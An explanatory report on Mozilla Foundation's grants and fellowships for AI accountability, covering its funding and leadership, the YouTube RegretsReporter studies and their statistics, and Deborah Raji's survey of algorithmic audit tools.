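# Mozilla Foundation's grants and fellowships for AI accountability and algorithmic auditing

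## What did Mozilla Foundation fund, and who was in charge?

Mozilla Foundation is an American non-profit founded in 2003. It owns Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. Since 2018 the foundation has paid programmers, academics and campaigners to examine AI systems and press their makers for answers. It has also paid universities to teach computing students about the social effects of what they build.

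Mozilla Foundation describes itself on its public wiki as the part of Mozilla that builds a movement through funding, advocacy, education and research, while the Corporation does the commercial work. The group has since grown to include Mozilla Ventures, which invests in startups, and Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source tools for AI developers. *Director, Portfolio Management*, a Mozilla job notice from September 2026, describes a central team, Mozilla.org, that allocates money among all these organisations.

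Most of that money comes from Firefox. The Corporation pays the Foundation royalties for using the Mozilla trademarks, and it gets most of its own revenue from search engines that pay to be the browser's default. Eric Muhlheim, the Corporation's finance chief, told a US court in May 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of its revenue and that Google supplies about 85% of that. Google's money therefore partly funded the Foundation's studies of YouTube, which Google owns, though the studies were critical. Other philanthropies have shared the cost of particular programmes. For example, the Ford Foundation co-funded the 2018–19 fellows who worked inside host organisations, according to Mozilla's announcement.

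### Why auditing from outside is hard

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is an independent evaluation of a named algorithmic system, done to hold someone accountable for the result. A language model's benchmark score is not an audit if nobody is accountable for it. A complaint about "algorithms" in general is not an audit either, because it isn't about a named system.

An internal auditor works for the organisation whose system is being audited, as an employee or contractor. An external auditor, such as a journalist, academic, campaigner or regulator, has no contract with that organisation. By these definitions, a consultancy that a company pays to check its hiring software is an internal auditor, even if its staff exercise independent judgment. An audit tool is any resource that helps with an audit, including software, datasets, checklists and documentation templates.

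External auditors usually have only a system's outputs, and often few of those, while internal auditors can ask for the code, the training data and the logs of what the system did to whom. On YouTube, for example, recommendations depend on what each viewer has watched before, and the company can change the ranking at any time, so an auditor learns very little from one person's screen. The auditor can set up fake accounts, but these don't replicate how people watch videos. Asking real users to hand over records of their own use (data donation) gives better evidence, but it requires many volunteers, who may not resemble other users.

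Companies can also block outside researchers. Their terms of service often forbid automated data collection, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension gathered political adverts from volunteers. Much of what Mozilla funded makes most sense as an attempt to get round these restrictions.

### From internet health to trustworthy AI

The Foundation's 2016 strategy aimed at "internet health", which could cover almost any concern of internet users and activists. According to its wiki, the Foundation learned from a 2018 evaluation of its programmes that it needed a more specific goal. In 2019 it chose "trustworthy AI", meaning AI with qualities such as privacy and fairness designed in from the start. In 2021 it narrowed the goal further, to transparency, bias and data stewardship (roughly, who controls data about people and on what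 terms).

The later programmes follow that list fairly closely. Grants for auditing tools belong under transparency and bias, and the Data Futures Lab under data stewardship. The fit is partly retrospective, because the Foundation launched its prize for ethics teaching in computer science in December 2018, before it had the new strategy.

| Programme | Years | Purpose | Money | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
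| Mozilla Fellowships | since 2015 | Support individuals with a project of their own, some of them inside a host organisation | In 2026, a stipend of $75,000 or $100,000, plus $25,000 for the project | Ziyaad Bhorat (2026) |
| Responsible Computing Challenge | from 2018 | Bring ethics and social context into university computing courses | Up to $3.5 million among 17 winners in the first phase | Kathy Pham, with a Mozilla programme officer |
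| YouTube Regrets and RegretsReporter | 2019–2022 | Study YouTube's recommendations through volunteers' data | No grants; Mozilla's own research | Brandi Geurkink (2021 study) |
| Data Futures Lab | 2021–2024 | Give people more control over data about them | Project grants | Global programs division |
| Mozilla Technology Fund | 2022–2024 | Support open-source projects, including audit tools | Up to $50,000 a project | Mehan Jayasuriya |
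| Open Source Audit Tooling project | from February 2022 | Find out which tools auditors have and which they lack | Fellowship | Deborah Raji |
| Incubator | since November 2025 | Help prototypes find users and lasting funds | $50,000 a project in the 2026 cohort, with $250,000 more for two of them | Lindsey Dodson |

Mozilla Foundation has awarded more than $33 million since 2015, according to *What We Fund*, its grantmaking overview. It counts 200 fellows, and the people it has funded come from 78 countries. The awards average a little over $3 million a year over about ten years. The Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era* valued its whole portfolio of movement-building programmes at $30 million a year. Awards therefore seem to be roughly a tenth of the programme budget, though the two figures cover different periods, and only part of the award money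 went to auditing.

### Who decided

Mark Surman ran the Foundation as Executive Director for 15 years, a period that included both the internet-health strategy and the turn to AI. Under him, J. Bob Alotta headed the global programs division, which housed the fellowships and grants, and Ashley Boyd headed advocacy, which produced the YouTube studies. People below them made the decisions about particular projects. Jayasuriya, a program officer, ran the Technology Fund. Pham, a founding member of the United States Digital Service (a team of technologists inside the federal government), co-ran the computing challenge while she was herself a Mozilla fellow. The Foundation liked having fellows help choose grantees and oversee awards, and counted this among the sources of its most effective work.

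Nabiha Syed succeeded Surman as Executive Director on 1 July 2024. She came from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom whose investigations of technology companies are a form of external auditing. When Mozilla Foundation announced her appointment, it put her in charge of both advocacy and philanthropy. Surman stayed on as President.

In July 2026 Mozilla's leadership page still listed Syed as Executive Director and Surman as President, but no longer listed Alotta. It also listed Angela Plohman as Chief Operating Officer and Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president, as head of the fellowships. Grantmaking is now part of Syed's office, and Lindsey Dodson was Director, Global Grants, in November 2025.

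Two recruitment notices from November 2026, including Jobmeerkat's *Chief of Staff to the CEO* (2026), mention a chief executive of the Foundation but do not name the person. Either Syed's post has a new title or someone else has taken over. The Jobmeerkat notice also mentions an Investment Committee with a part in funding decisions, so programme officers may now have less say in which projects are chosen.

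### What an outside evaluation found

In about 2021 the Foundation brought in Superbloom, a design non-profit then called Simply Secure, to assess five years of fellowships and awards. Superbloom ran three surveys and held 47 interviews with past and present fellows and grantees, other funders, and staff of the Foundation and the Corporation. It also reviewed Mozilla's internal documents and data.

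Superbloom had worked with Mozilla before, on projects including YouTube Regrets, and its executive director, Georgia Bullen, had mentored a Mozilla fellow in 2016. It was therefore closer to an internal auditor than an external one. Many of the people it interviewed had also received or distributed Mozilla funding, so they had reasons to speak well of it. For these reasons, Superbloom's critical findings deserve more weight than its favorable ones.

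The favourable findings are that the programmes launched careers and that fellows valued their cohort and its contacts long after the funding ended. But Superbloom found few sources of follow-on funding for people who came out of the programmes. Fellows trained to work in the public interest can therefore finish with no obvious job in it, while companies pay more than civil society and recruit harder.

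Superbloom also found that nobody could say very precisely what the money had achieved. It wrote that every funder struggles to define impact, and that what a funder can measure is individual stories and shifts in how people talk about a subject. It suggested that Mozilla map its networks of fellows and grantees, to trace influence from one person or project to the next, and keep a public database of what it had funded. But it warned that a funder has to build in such tracking from the start, so it can't help with programmes that have already ended.

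The Foundation's own account of its impact, which accompanied the evaluation, illustrates the difficulty. Its most prominent example is Paola Villarreal, a 2015 Mozilla fellow who worked with the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston. She built a map of arrests that the union's lawyers used in court, and the Foundation credits her work with helping to reverse the convictions of 22,000 people. That figure is close to the roughly 21,000 drug cases that Massachusetts prosecutors dropped in April 2017 because a state chemist, Annie Dookhan, had faked test results. If those are the convictions in question, they were reversed in large part because of Dookhan's misconduct and years of litigation. It is unclear how much the map contributed.

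The evaluation came too early to cover the Technology Fund or Raji's project, which both began in 2022. It provides evidence about how Mozilla funds people, but only indirect evidence about whether its auditing grants worked.

### The cuts of 2024 and the pause in grants

On 30 October 2024, four months into the job, Syed emailed staff that the advocacy and global programs divisions were no longer part of the Foundation's structure. About 30% of the staff lost their jobs. TechCrunch, which reported the email the following week, put the headcount before the cuts at around 120, so the layoffs would be about 36 people.

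The Foundation said it was reorganising to focus its work. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's communications chief, said that becoming more agile and effective meant ending some past work. Syed similarly told staff that the work that had brought the Foundation this far would not get it to its next goal. Although it had just closed its campaigning arm, the Foundation said that advocacy remained a critical tool and that it was rethinking how to do it.

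The reply is partly right, since the Foundation does still campaign. In September 2026 it put up posters around New York that mocked Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk and contrasted them with Mozilla fellows (The News International, *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign*, 2026). But such posters don't measure what a recommendation system does. The 2025 team list on the Foundation's wiki has no advocacy or research team, and puts "mobilization" under fundraising. The closures mattered more for auditing than the headline percentage suggests, because the two closed divisions had produced the YouTube studies and run the grants.

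The Foundation also paused new grantmaking in this period. In *What We Fund*, it described new programmes as "on hold" while it worked out a strategy, and it accepted no applications. The notice is undated, but in it the Foundation treated the 2024 and 2025 fellows as current and promised news "in 2025", so it dates from late 2024 or early 2025. Existing fellowships continued. The pause lasted about a year, until the Foundation announced its Incubator in *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) on 6 November 2025.

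### What runs in 2026

Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* describes a fellowship for up to ten people, with two tracks. Embedded fellows receive a $75,000 stipend and a $25,000 project budget, and work on a problem that a host organisation has chosen. Independent fellows receive $100,000 and the same project budget, and choose their own problem. Direct payments to the cohort therefore total at most $1.25 million. Fellows keep the rights to what they make but must release their code and non-confidential material under open licences.

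"Auditing AI Systems" is one of six focus areas; others include privacy and climate justice. The hosts' requests suggest that it makes up less than a sixth of the programme. None of the seven hosts asks for an audit of a named algorithmic system. Baraza Media Lab, in Kenya, comes closest, with a project on the risks of AI, including bias, for African journalism. Bellingcat, the investigative collective, wants someone to look for security flaws in the tools that investigators use, and another host wants help with quantum computing software. Any real auditing would more likely come from the independent track, where it depends on who applied.

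The Foundation promised to announce the fellows in June 2026. In late July its fellowship page, *Supporting tech's next leaders*, still showed only the eleven from 2025. Rose Njeri Tunguru is probably in the new cohort, since the September posters featured her and she is not among those eleven. She is building a system that lets Kenyans check election results for themselves. This independent verification is similar to an audit, but it checks a vote count, not an algorithm.

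The other programme is Democracy x AI, the Incubator's second cohort. Ten projects receive $50,000 each, and two of them will later receive another $250,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Mozilla Foundation asked on the application form for projects that strengthen democratic practice. The selection criteria, as reproduced by Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, include a clear understanding of the problem and the community it affects, potential impact, openness, and a prospect of continuing after the grant ends. Applicants could submit a first proposal from 12 February to 16 March, and the chosen teams were to start a 12-month programme in June.

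Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* drew 1,073 applications from 114 countries, by the Foundation's count, and fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. The Foundation listed algorithmic accountability among its priorities when it announced the cohort, and the auditing and governance of AI systems was among the subjects that drew the most interest. However, the Foundation breaks the applications down only by broad theme. The largest theme, at 44%, is trust in institutions and their accountability, which covers much more than audits, including tools for following legislation. The Foundation describes the ten winners collectively as tools and systems that keep human judgment at the centre of democratic life, a description that fits building new systems better than auditing existing ones.

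The clearest example of an audit tool in the Incubator is EDIA, which communities can use to test large language models for bias. Its maker, the Argentine non-profit Fundación Vía Libre, is part of the Incubator's first cohort, which the Foundation announced in November 2025. The other three teams in that cohort measure methane, air quality and the carbon footprint of software.

In November 2026 the Foundation was hiring a head for a new Studio. According to the summary in Jobmeerkat's *VP, Mozilla Studio* (2026), that person will take over an active portfolio that includes the Foundation's current AI initiatives and choose which projects to back, extend or stop.

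## What did volunteers' data show about YouTube's recommendations?

Mozilla began its research on YouTube in September 2019 by asking the public for stories about videos they wished they had never clicked. The next month it published 28 of the stories. In one, a parent described a 10-year-old who went looking for dance videos, ended up watching videos that promoted extreme dieting, and began restricting what she ate and drank. Mozilla also met YouTube staff and asked the company to release more data about its recommendations, without success.

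Such stories can't show how often something happens. To measure that, Mozilla also needed records of the videos people watched without complaint. So it built RegretsReporter, an extension for the desktop versions of Firefox and Chrome, and released it in September 2020. Reset Tech, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work. Brandi Geurkink, then Mozilla's senior manager of advocacy, and the data scientist Jesse McCrosky wrote up the results in Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021).

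### What the extension recorded

A volunteer who regretted watching a video clicked the extension's icon to open a report form. The form listed reasons such as "It was untrue" and "It was bizarre", according to Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, and volunteers could write in their own. They could also rate the severity and add a comment. The extension then sent Mozilla the video's title, description and view count, and how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a search or a recommendation. If the volunteer agreed, it also sent a trail of up to five YouTube pages from the previous five hours.

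The extension ran in the background and counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla could then calculate the rate of regrets per 10,000 videos watched. The extension also sent the volunteer's country, which it inferred from their internet address.

Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. It wanted to hear about the full range of bad experiences, including those with videos that break no rules, and it thought harm often comes from what YouTube shows someone over time rather than from any single video. The drawback is that what counts as a regret can differ between volunteers. One may report only racist videos while another reports anything annoying, and the total includes both.

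### The 2021 results

Mozilla reported 37,380 volunteers in 190 countries, but most of them supplied only viewing counts. The 3,362 reports came from 1,662 people, about 4% of the volunteers, in 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021. Geurkink and McCrosky excluded two people who had filed 231 and 109 reports. They also stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. That is reasonable for people who had forgotten about the extension, but it lowers the viewing total used to calculate regret rates and so raises every rate.

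A working group of experts drew up a framework for classifying the videos, based on YouTube's own Community Guidelines. Research assistants at the University of Exeter then assessed 1,141 of the reports, about a third. For each video, they judged whether it should be on YouTube and whether YouTube should recommend it. They answered no to at least one of these questions for about 12% of the videos, so nearly nine in ten regretted videos were acceptable under YouTube's rules, as the assistants understood them. Misinformation was the largest category among the rest, accounting for about a third of only about 140 videos.

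By June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported, about 9%, were no longer on YouTube. Together they had received 160 million views. Mozilla concluded that YouTube recommends videos that violate its own policies, and it clearly had done so in several cases. But YouTube gave no reason why nearly 40% of the missing videos that Mozilla analysed were unavailable, and uploaders had deleted or hidden some of the others. Tubefilter (2021) was therefore wrong to report that YouTube had removed all 189 for breaking its guidelines or infringing copyright.

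Volunteers in countries where English is not the primary language reported regrets at a 60% higher rate than volunteers elsewhere (17.5 per 10,000 videos, against 11.0). Mozilla took this as a sign that YouTube polices other languages less well. That is plausible, since YouTube first restricted "borderline" content (videos that come close to breaking its rules) in English-speaking countries. However, the extension's interface was only in English, so volunteers in countries such as Brazil and Germany were probably not typical of people there. Geurkink and McCrosky acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting might also explain the gap.

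Their 95% confidence intervals, 16.8 to 18.3 and 10.4 to 11.7, are about as narrow as they would be if every report had come from a different person. But the average reporter filed two reports and a few filed dozens, so the real uncertainty is larger, though probably not large enough to explain a difference of this size.

### Would chance alone give 71%?

YouTube's recommendations had led volunteers to 71% of the videos they regretted watching. Mozilla presented this under the heading "The algorithm is the problem". But *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (Tubefilter, 2018) reports that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, announced that figure in January 2018. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, objected in July 2021 that if recommendations account for most viewing, they should account for most regrets too.

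If volunteers watched 10,000 videos, 7,000 of them from recommendations, and regretted one in 1,000 regardless of how they found it, they would regret seven recommended videos and three others. Recommendations would account for 70% of the regrets even though they were no worse than any other route. The 71% figure on its own is therefore almost no evidence against the algorithm.

Mohan's 70% was a share of the time people spent watching all of YouTube, and he gave the figure more than two years before the study. The example uses it as a share of videos, as Mozilla did in a newsletter. If recommended videos run longer than others, they make up less than 70% of the videos people watch, and their 71% share of regrets would be somewhat more than expected by chance.

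Geurkink and McCrosky made a better comparison in the same report. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. The rate for recommended videos is 45% higher (Mozilla gave the difference as 40%). Newton's objection doesn't affect these rates, because each one accounts for how many videos people watched by that route.

The rates also suggest that the 70% figure was wrong for these volunteers. If 7,000 of 10,000 videos had come from recommendations and the rest from searches, we would expect 9.7 regrets from recommendations and 2.9 from searches, which would put recommendations' share at 77%. For that share to be 71%, either recommendations supplied only about 63% of the videos, or other routes, such as direct links, led to more regrets than searches did.

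The data show only that these volunteers were about 45% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. That doesn't mean YouTube's recommendation algorithm is worse than its search algorithm, because people who search usually know what they want and would probably regret fewer of those videos even if the recommendations were very good. The gap is also small in absolute terms, about four videos in 10,000.

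### Who volunteered, and how YouTube replied

Mozilla recruited volunteers mostly from its own network, with some paid promotion, so many had probably heard its criticisms of YouTube before they installed the RegretsReporter browser extension. All of them knew that Mozilla was collecting their data. Mozilla lists these biases in its notes on the public dataset, and adds that the extension missed all viewing on phones and that fake reports were not systematically filtered out.

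This makes 13.9 per 10,000 a poor estimate for all YouTube users. It could be too high, because the volunteers were looking out for bad videos, or too low, because people often don't fill in a form. The comparison with searches is more reliable, since both rates come from the same pool of volunteers, but people who distrust recommendations may be quicker to report recommended videos.

Other researchers have reduced this problem by recruiting from survey panels. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) also used a browser extension, but the researchers gave it to panel members and collected their browsing history from the year before installation. They could therefore connect what people watched with what they believed. The results highlighted subscriptions and links from other sites, which Mozilla's comparison of recommendations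 with searches leaves out.

In The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds* (2021), YouTube said it had made over 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that consumption of borderline content from its recommendations was now "significantly below 1%". It questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and said it couldn't check the findings because Mozilla hadn't shared the full data.

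The last complaint was fair, although outsiders couldn't check YouTube's figure either. The two sides' numbers are consistent, since volunteers regretted about 0.14% of the recommended videos they watched, which is also well below 1%.

### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used an experiment to test whether YouTube stops recommending a kind of video when a user asks it to. The experiment used a new version of the extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video.

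According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the software assigned each volunteer at random to one of six groups. In four of them, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the user's watch history. In the control group, clicking it sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, so that the researchers could see how often people used YouTube's own controls.

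Of the 22,722 volunteers who took part between December 2021 and June 2022, only 6,147 rejected a video, and they rejected about five each on average. The researchers paired every rejected video with each of YouTube's later recommendations to the same person, and called a recommendation "bad" if the two videos were too similar. For example, if someone rejects a video attacking vaccines, and YouTube then recommends a cat video, a music video and another video attacking vaccines, that makes three pairs, and the third recommendation is bad. Another team of Exeter assistants judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest.

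In the control group, 39% of the pairs that the assistants judged were bad. The rate was 35% for "Dislike" and "Not interested", 28% for removal from watch history, and 22% for "Don't recommend channel". These are percentages of pairs, not of users, as Tubefilter (2022) reported. Mozilla's public summary, *Does this button work?*, converts them into the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, and concludes that even the most effective signal prevented less than half.

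This design supports stronger conclusions than the 2021 one. The volunteers were still unrepresentative, but the signals were assigned at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes, habits and opinions of YouTube. The control group also had the same button to press. A difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the signal caused it, at least for people like these volunteers.

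The size of the effect is less certain. Most recommendations have nothing to do with a rejected video, and the model estimated a bad rate of only 2.3% across all pairs in the control group. To make sure the assistants saw enough bad pairs, the researchers used an early version of the model to choose most of the pairs. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the experiment, warns that the resulting rates don't represent all recommendations but says that comparisons between groups remain valid.

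That is probably right about which buttons work best, but choosing pairs this way can make a button look less effective than it is. Suppose 23 of every 1,000 recommendations in the control group are bad, and "Don't recommend channel" cuts this to 10, a fall of 57%. If the assistants are 27 times as likely to see any given bad pair as any given good one, then 39% of the pairs they see from the control group will be bad, compared with 21% from the group using the button. These are almost exactly the published rates, and the fall from one to the other is less than half. So the best button may have prevented more than half of the bad recommendations.

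An independent test gave a different ranking. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of that topic.

| Signal | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Homepage recommendations on the topic removed (Liu and colleagues' accounts) |
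|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% for recommended videos, 45% for videos already watched |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

Persistence probably explains part of the difference. The automated accounts acted up to 40 times against a single topic and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos on any subject and went on watching whatever they liked. Some volunteers may also have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected, or used YouTube's own buttons as well, as Liu and colleagues pointed out. Their experiment was more tightly controlled but had only five accounts for each combination of method and topic. It found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, where Mozilla also found weaker effects than on the homepage.

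The two studies suggest that a determined user can remove most videos on a topic from the homepage, but an occasional click does little. Many people never click at all. When Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube, about 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about twice as often when they had its more visible button, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

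YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation, and Ricks and McCrosky had conceded that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic.

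But the objection doesn't apply to everything Ricks and McCrosky found. "Don't recommend channel" reduced the share of recommendations from the rejected video's channel from 0.4% to 0.1%, but a user would expect none. Some volunteers may have returned to the channel through a search, though Ricks and McCrosky doubted that this explained every case. Liu and colleagues also found that "Not interested" reduced recommendations from channels on which their accounts had never used it, so in practice that button did affect whole topics.

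### What followed

On the extension's download page, *RegretsReporter by Firefox*, Mozilla says the 2021 study made YouTube change its algorithm and publish more about how it works. Mozilla doesn't identify the changes there, and YouTube didn't credit Mozilla with any changes when it replied to the two studies. YouTube had already made the 30 changes it cited in July 2021, so they can't have been a response to the 2021 study, though Mozilla's earlier campaign may have added to the pressure.

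Mozilla's claim to have influenced lawmakers is similarly hard to test. Mozilla's *RegretsReporter Dataset* says that the data "shaped public policy" and that policymakers in Europe and the US noticed the flaws it revealed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling, much as Mozilla had recommended. But the European Commission had proposed the Act before the 2021 study came out, so at most the study strengthened the case for a law already in progress.

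The influence on other researchers is easier to see. Liu and colleagues described the 2022 study as the first quantitative test of YouTube's buttons and designed their own study to fill its gaps. The University of Exeter and Instituto Vero, a Brazilian organisation, worked with Mozilla on a similar extension, Viu Política, to study political videos around Brazil's 2022 elections.

Mozilla later released data from all three projects for anyone to use. The files include 4,760 regretted videos from the first study, and 20,633 rejected videos and 96 million recommendations from the second. Mozilla removed anything that would link a video to a person, to protect the volunteers. The listed fields also omit how a volunteer reached a video and which experimental group they were in. Outsiders can study what people rejected, but they can't recalculate the 71% figure or the effect of each button.

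When Mozilla announced the release, Geurkink said projects like RegretsReporter require more resources than independent researchers and journalists on small budgets have. McCrosky said the release should add to the pressure on platforms to share data themselves, not replace it.

In July 2026 Firefox users could still download the extension, but Mozilla had not updated it since December 2022. Firefox-Stats, a site that tracks browser extensions, counted about 6,900 users on Firefox and 5,000 on Chrome in around January 2025. It also lists the Firefox version as using Manifest V2, an older extension format that Chrome stopped supporting in 2025. The Chrome version has the same version number, so it probably uses the same format and no longer works. The Firefox version may still work unless YouTube's later redesigns have broken its button. Probably no one still analyses the data it collects,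 since the Foundation closed the division behind the studies in 2024.

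## What did Deborah Raji's project find that auditors lack?

Deborah Raji had studied audits from inside and outside companies before she ran the Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) project for Mozilla. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later found that the companies named in the audit had improved their software. Raji also led the writing of a 2020 guide to internal auditing.

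From autumn 2020 Raji was a fellow of the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded. Raji studied how auditors design their work and what obstacles they face. She began working with Mozilla a year later.

In 2022 the Foundation also announced its Senior Trustworthy AI Fellowships. One fellow was Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who had audited 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators then withdrew. She joined Raji's team, along with Victor Ojewale of Brown University, Ryan Steed of Carnegie Mellon and Briana Vecchione of the research institute Data & Society. In 2024, when the team's two main papers came out, Raji was at both Mozilla and the University of California, Berkeley.

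### What the project planned and what it delivered

Mozilla gave the project two questions: what tools and resources auditors need to achieve their goals, and how to encourage people to build them. The project focused on open-source tools in the belief that sharing them also helps a community settle on common norms and vocabulary.

The plan had three phases. Raji would first survey and sort the existing tools, then choose among possible remedies for the gaps, and finally carry one out. Nearly all the public results come from the first phase. They are the two papers and an online database of tools that anyone can contribute to.

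The database is the closest thing to the tool hub the project proposed. But Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) still listed a central repository of tools, guidelines and procedures among auditors' needs in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, so they evidently didn't think the database was enough. Neither paper mentions the proposed audit challenge, which probably never ran.

### Counting the tools

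Ojewale and colleagues started in August 2022 with a list of 148 tools. They took these from academic audits, news articles, government and law-firm reports, and earlier lists, but more than half came from projects and organisations they already knew through their work. They then searched Google and GitHub, focusing on the kinds of tool they had few examples of. By September 2023 they had 390 tools, which they sorted into seven stages of an audit.

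A hiring audit illustrates the stages. Suppose rejected applicants complain about a company's hiring software, and an auditor decides to investigate (harms discovery). The auditor needs a standard, such as the American "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditor then gets data, either from the company (transparency infrastructure) or from volunteers and test applications (data collection). If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 60%, and the software fails the test (performance analysis). Finally, the auditor has to explain the result to people who don't read statistics (audit communication) and press the company to change (advocacy).

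| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Example | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Choose which systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm | 43–45 |
| Standards identification and management | Decide what to expect of a system | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 184–194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a system or its data through access that the operator controls | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 12–13 |
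| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets | 42–43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how a system behaves | IBM's AI Fairness 360 | 116–126 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which displays datasets visually | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise a response to the results | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting benefit cuts made by algorithms | 13–14 |

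These counts are ranges because the text and table of the 2024 preprint disagree slightly. Both sets of counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reports that a later version of the study covers 435 tools. The discrepancies are too small to change the main result, which is that tools for standards and performance analysis outnumber those for harms discovery, communication and advocacy by about five to one.

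### Does a low count mean a gap?

The team searched hardest at the stages where it had few examples, so it probably undercounted the crowded stages more than the sparse ones. In that respect, the method makes the imbalance more believable.

However, the counts also depend on what qualifies as an audit tool. The team counted Westlaw, a general database of court cases, as an advocacy tool because auditors can use it to find precedents. By that reasoning, a spreadsheet or a website builder could be a communication tool, and there would be far more than two communication tools. Auditors may have little use for special software to write a press release. The team also found no public registry of audit reports, which is better evidence of a gap because no ordinary program would replace one.

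High counts can be misleading too. The standards stage includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of its tools include code or data. Only six tools help auditors set standards with the people a system affects. Some auditors found the available checklists too vague to apply, while others found them too narrow. One wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness.

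Auditors had plenty of working software for performance analysis, but they didn't always trust it. The most popular of these tools on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Other researchers have argued that people easily misuse its estimates, for example by treating them as advice on how to get a different decision. Performance analysis tools were also more often proprietary (30%, against 22% overall), so outsiders can't always check how they work.

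### What the auditors said

Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies, to find out which tools they use. Many built their own because existing tools often didn't fit the system they were examining. One internal auditor added that controlling the test infrastructure gave the team's conclusions more weight within the company.

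Home-made tools need constant repair. A journalist described writing custom scrapers (programs that collect data from websites) for almost every investigation and said they "break all the time". Interviewees wanted funders to pay for maintenance as well as new tools. The same journalist suggested putting expiry dates on tools so that nobody would rely on an outdated one.

Getting data was one of the difficulties auditors raised most often. One at a civil society organisation wished for "something to force people to give me their data", and complained that companies mostly give access to people who will say nice things about the technology. Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for data that researchers used to get cheaply or for free. Companies built about nine of the twelve transparency tools in the survey, so the organisations being audited often control this route to the data.

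Auditors who collect data independently risk retaliation. When Facebook disabled the New York University researchers' accounts in 2021, it suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required this. It backed down from that claim after the FTC called it inaccurate. Auditors also feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. Court rulings in 2020 and 2021 made prosecution for breaking a website's terms of service much less likely, but a platform can still sue or close accounts. The journalist with the scrapers said launching a single tool took an "insane" amount of legal work.

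Data also takes a lot of work to use once an auditor has it. For one government auditor, 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. The survey found no tools made specifically for cleaning or managing audit data.

### How far to trust the interviews

The team recruited a convenience sample through its own professional networks and their referrals. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were in North America and five in Europe, and about a quarter of the 35 participants took part in a single group interview at a government agency. The results can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is among auditors generally.

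A larger 2022 study, in which Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 auditors, had similar results. More than 65% said their work lacked accountability, meaning a commitment by the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. While 62% used existing tools, only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Raji worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

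The team searched for tools in English and found mostly Western ones. It also tried some translated queries on search engines such as Baidu but found nothing new, and concluded that its method had probably missed tools from elsewhere.

Ojewale and colleagues also disclose that a prominent American foundation paid for the project, and two of the five authors were affiliated with Mozilla Foundation. They recommend, among other things, that foundations prioritise open-source audit tools. This recommendation suited Mozilla, which was already funding such tools, so it deserves more caution than the complaints about data, which came from interviewees at many organisations.

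### Which audits had consequences?

A tool is only useful for accountability if the resulting audit changes something. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues asked how often that happens. They compared 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 with audits by journalists, law firms, consultancies, civil society and government.

They counted an assessment as an audit only if it tested the system against stated expectations and the assessors were separate from the engineers who built it. Papers that only tried a fairness measure on a hypothetical model didn't qualify.

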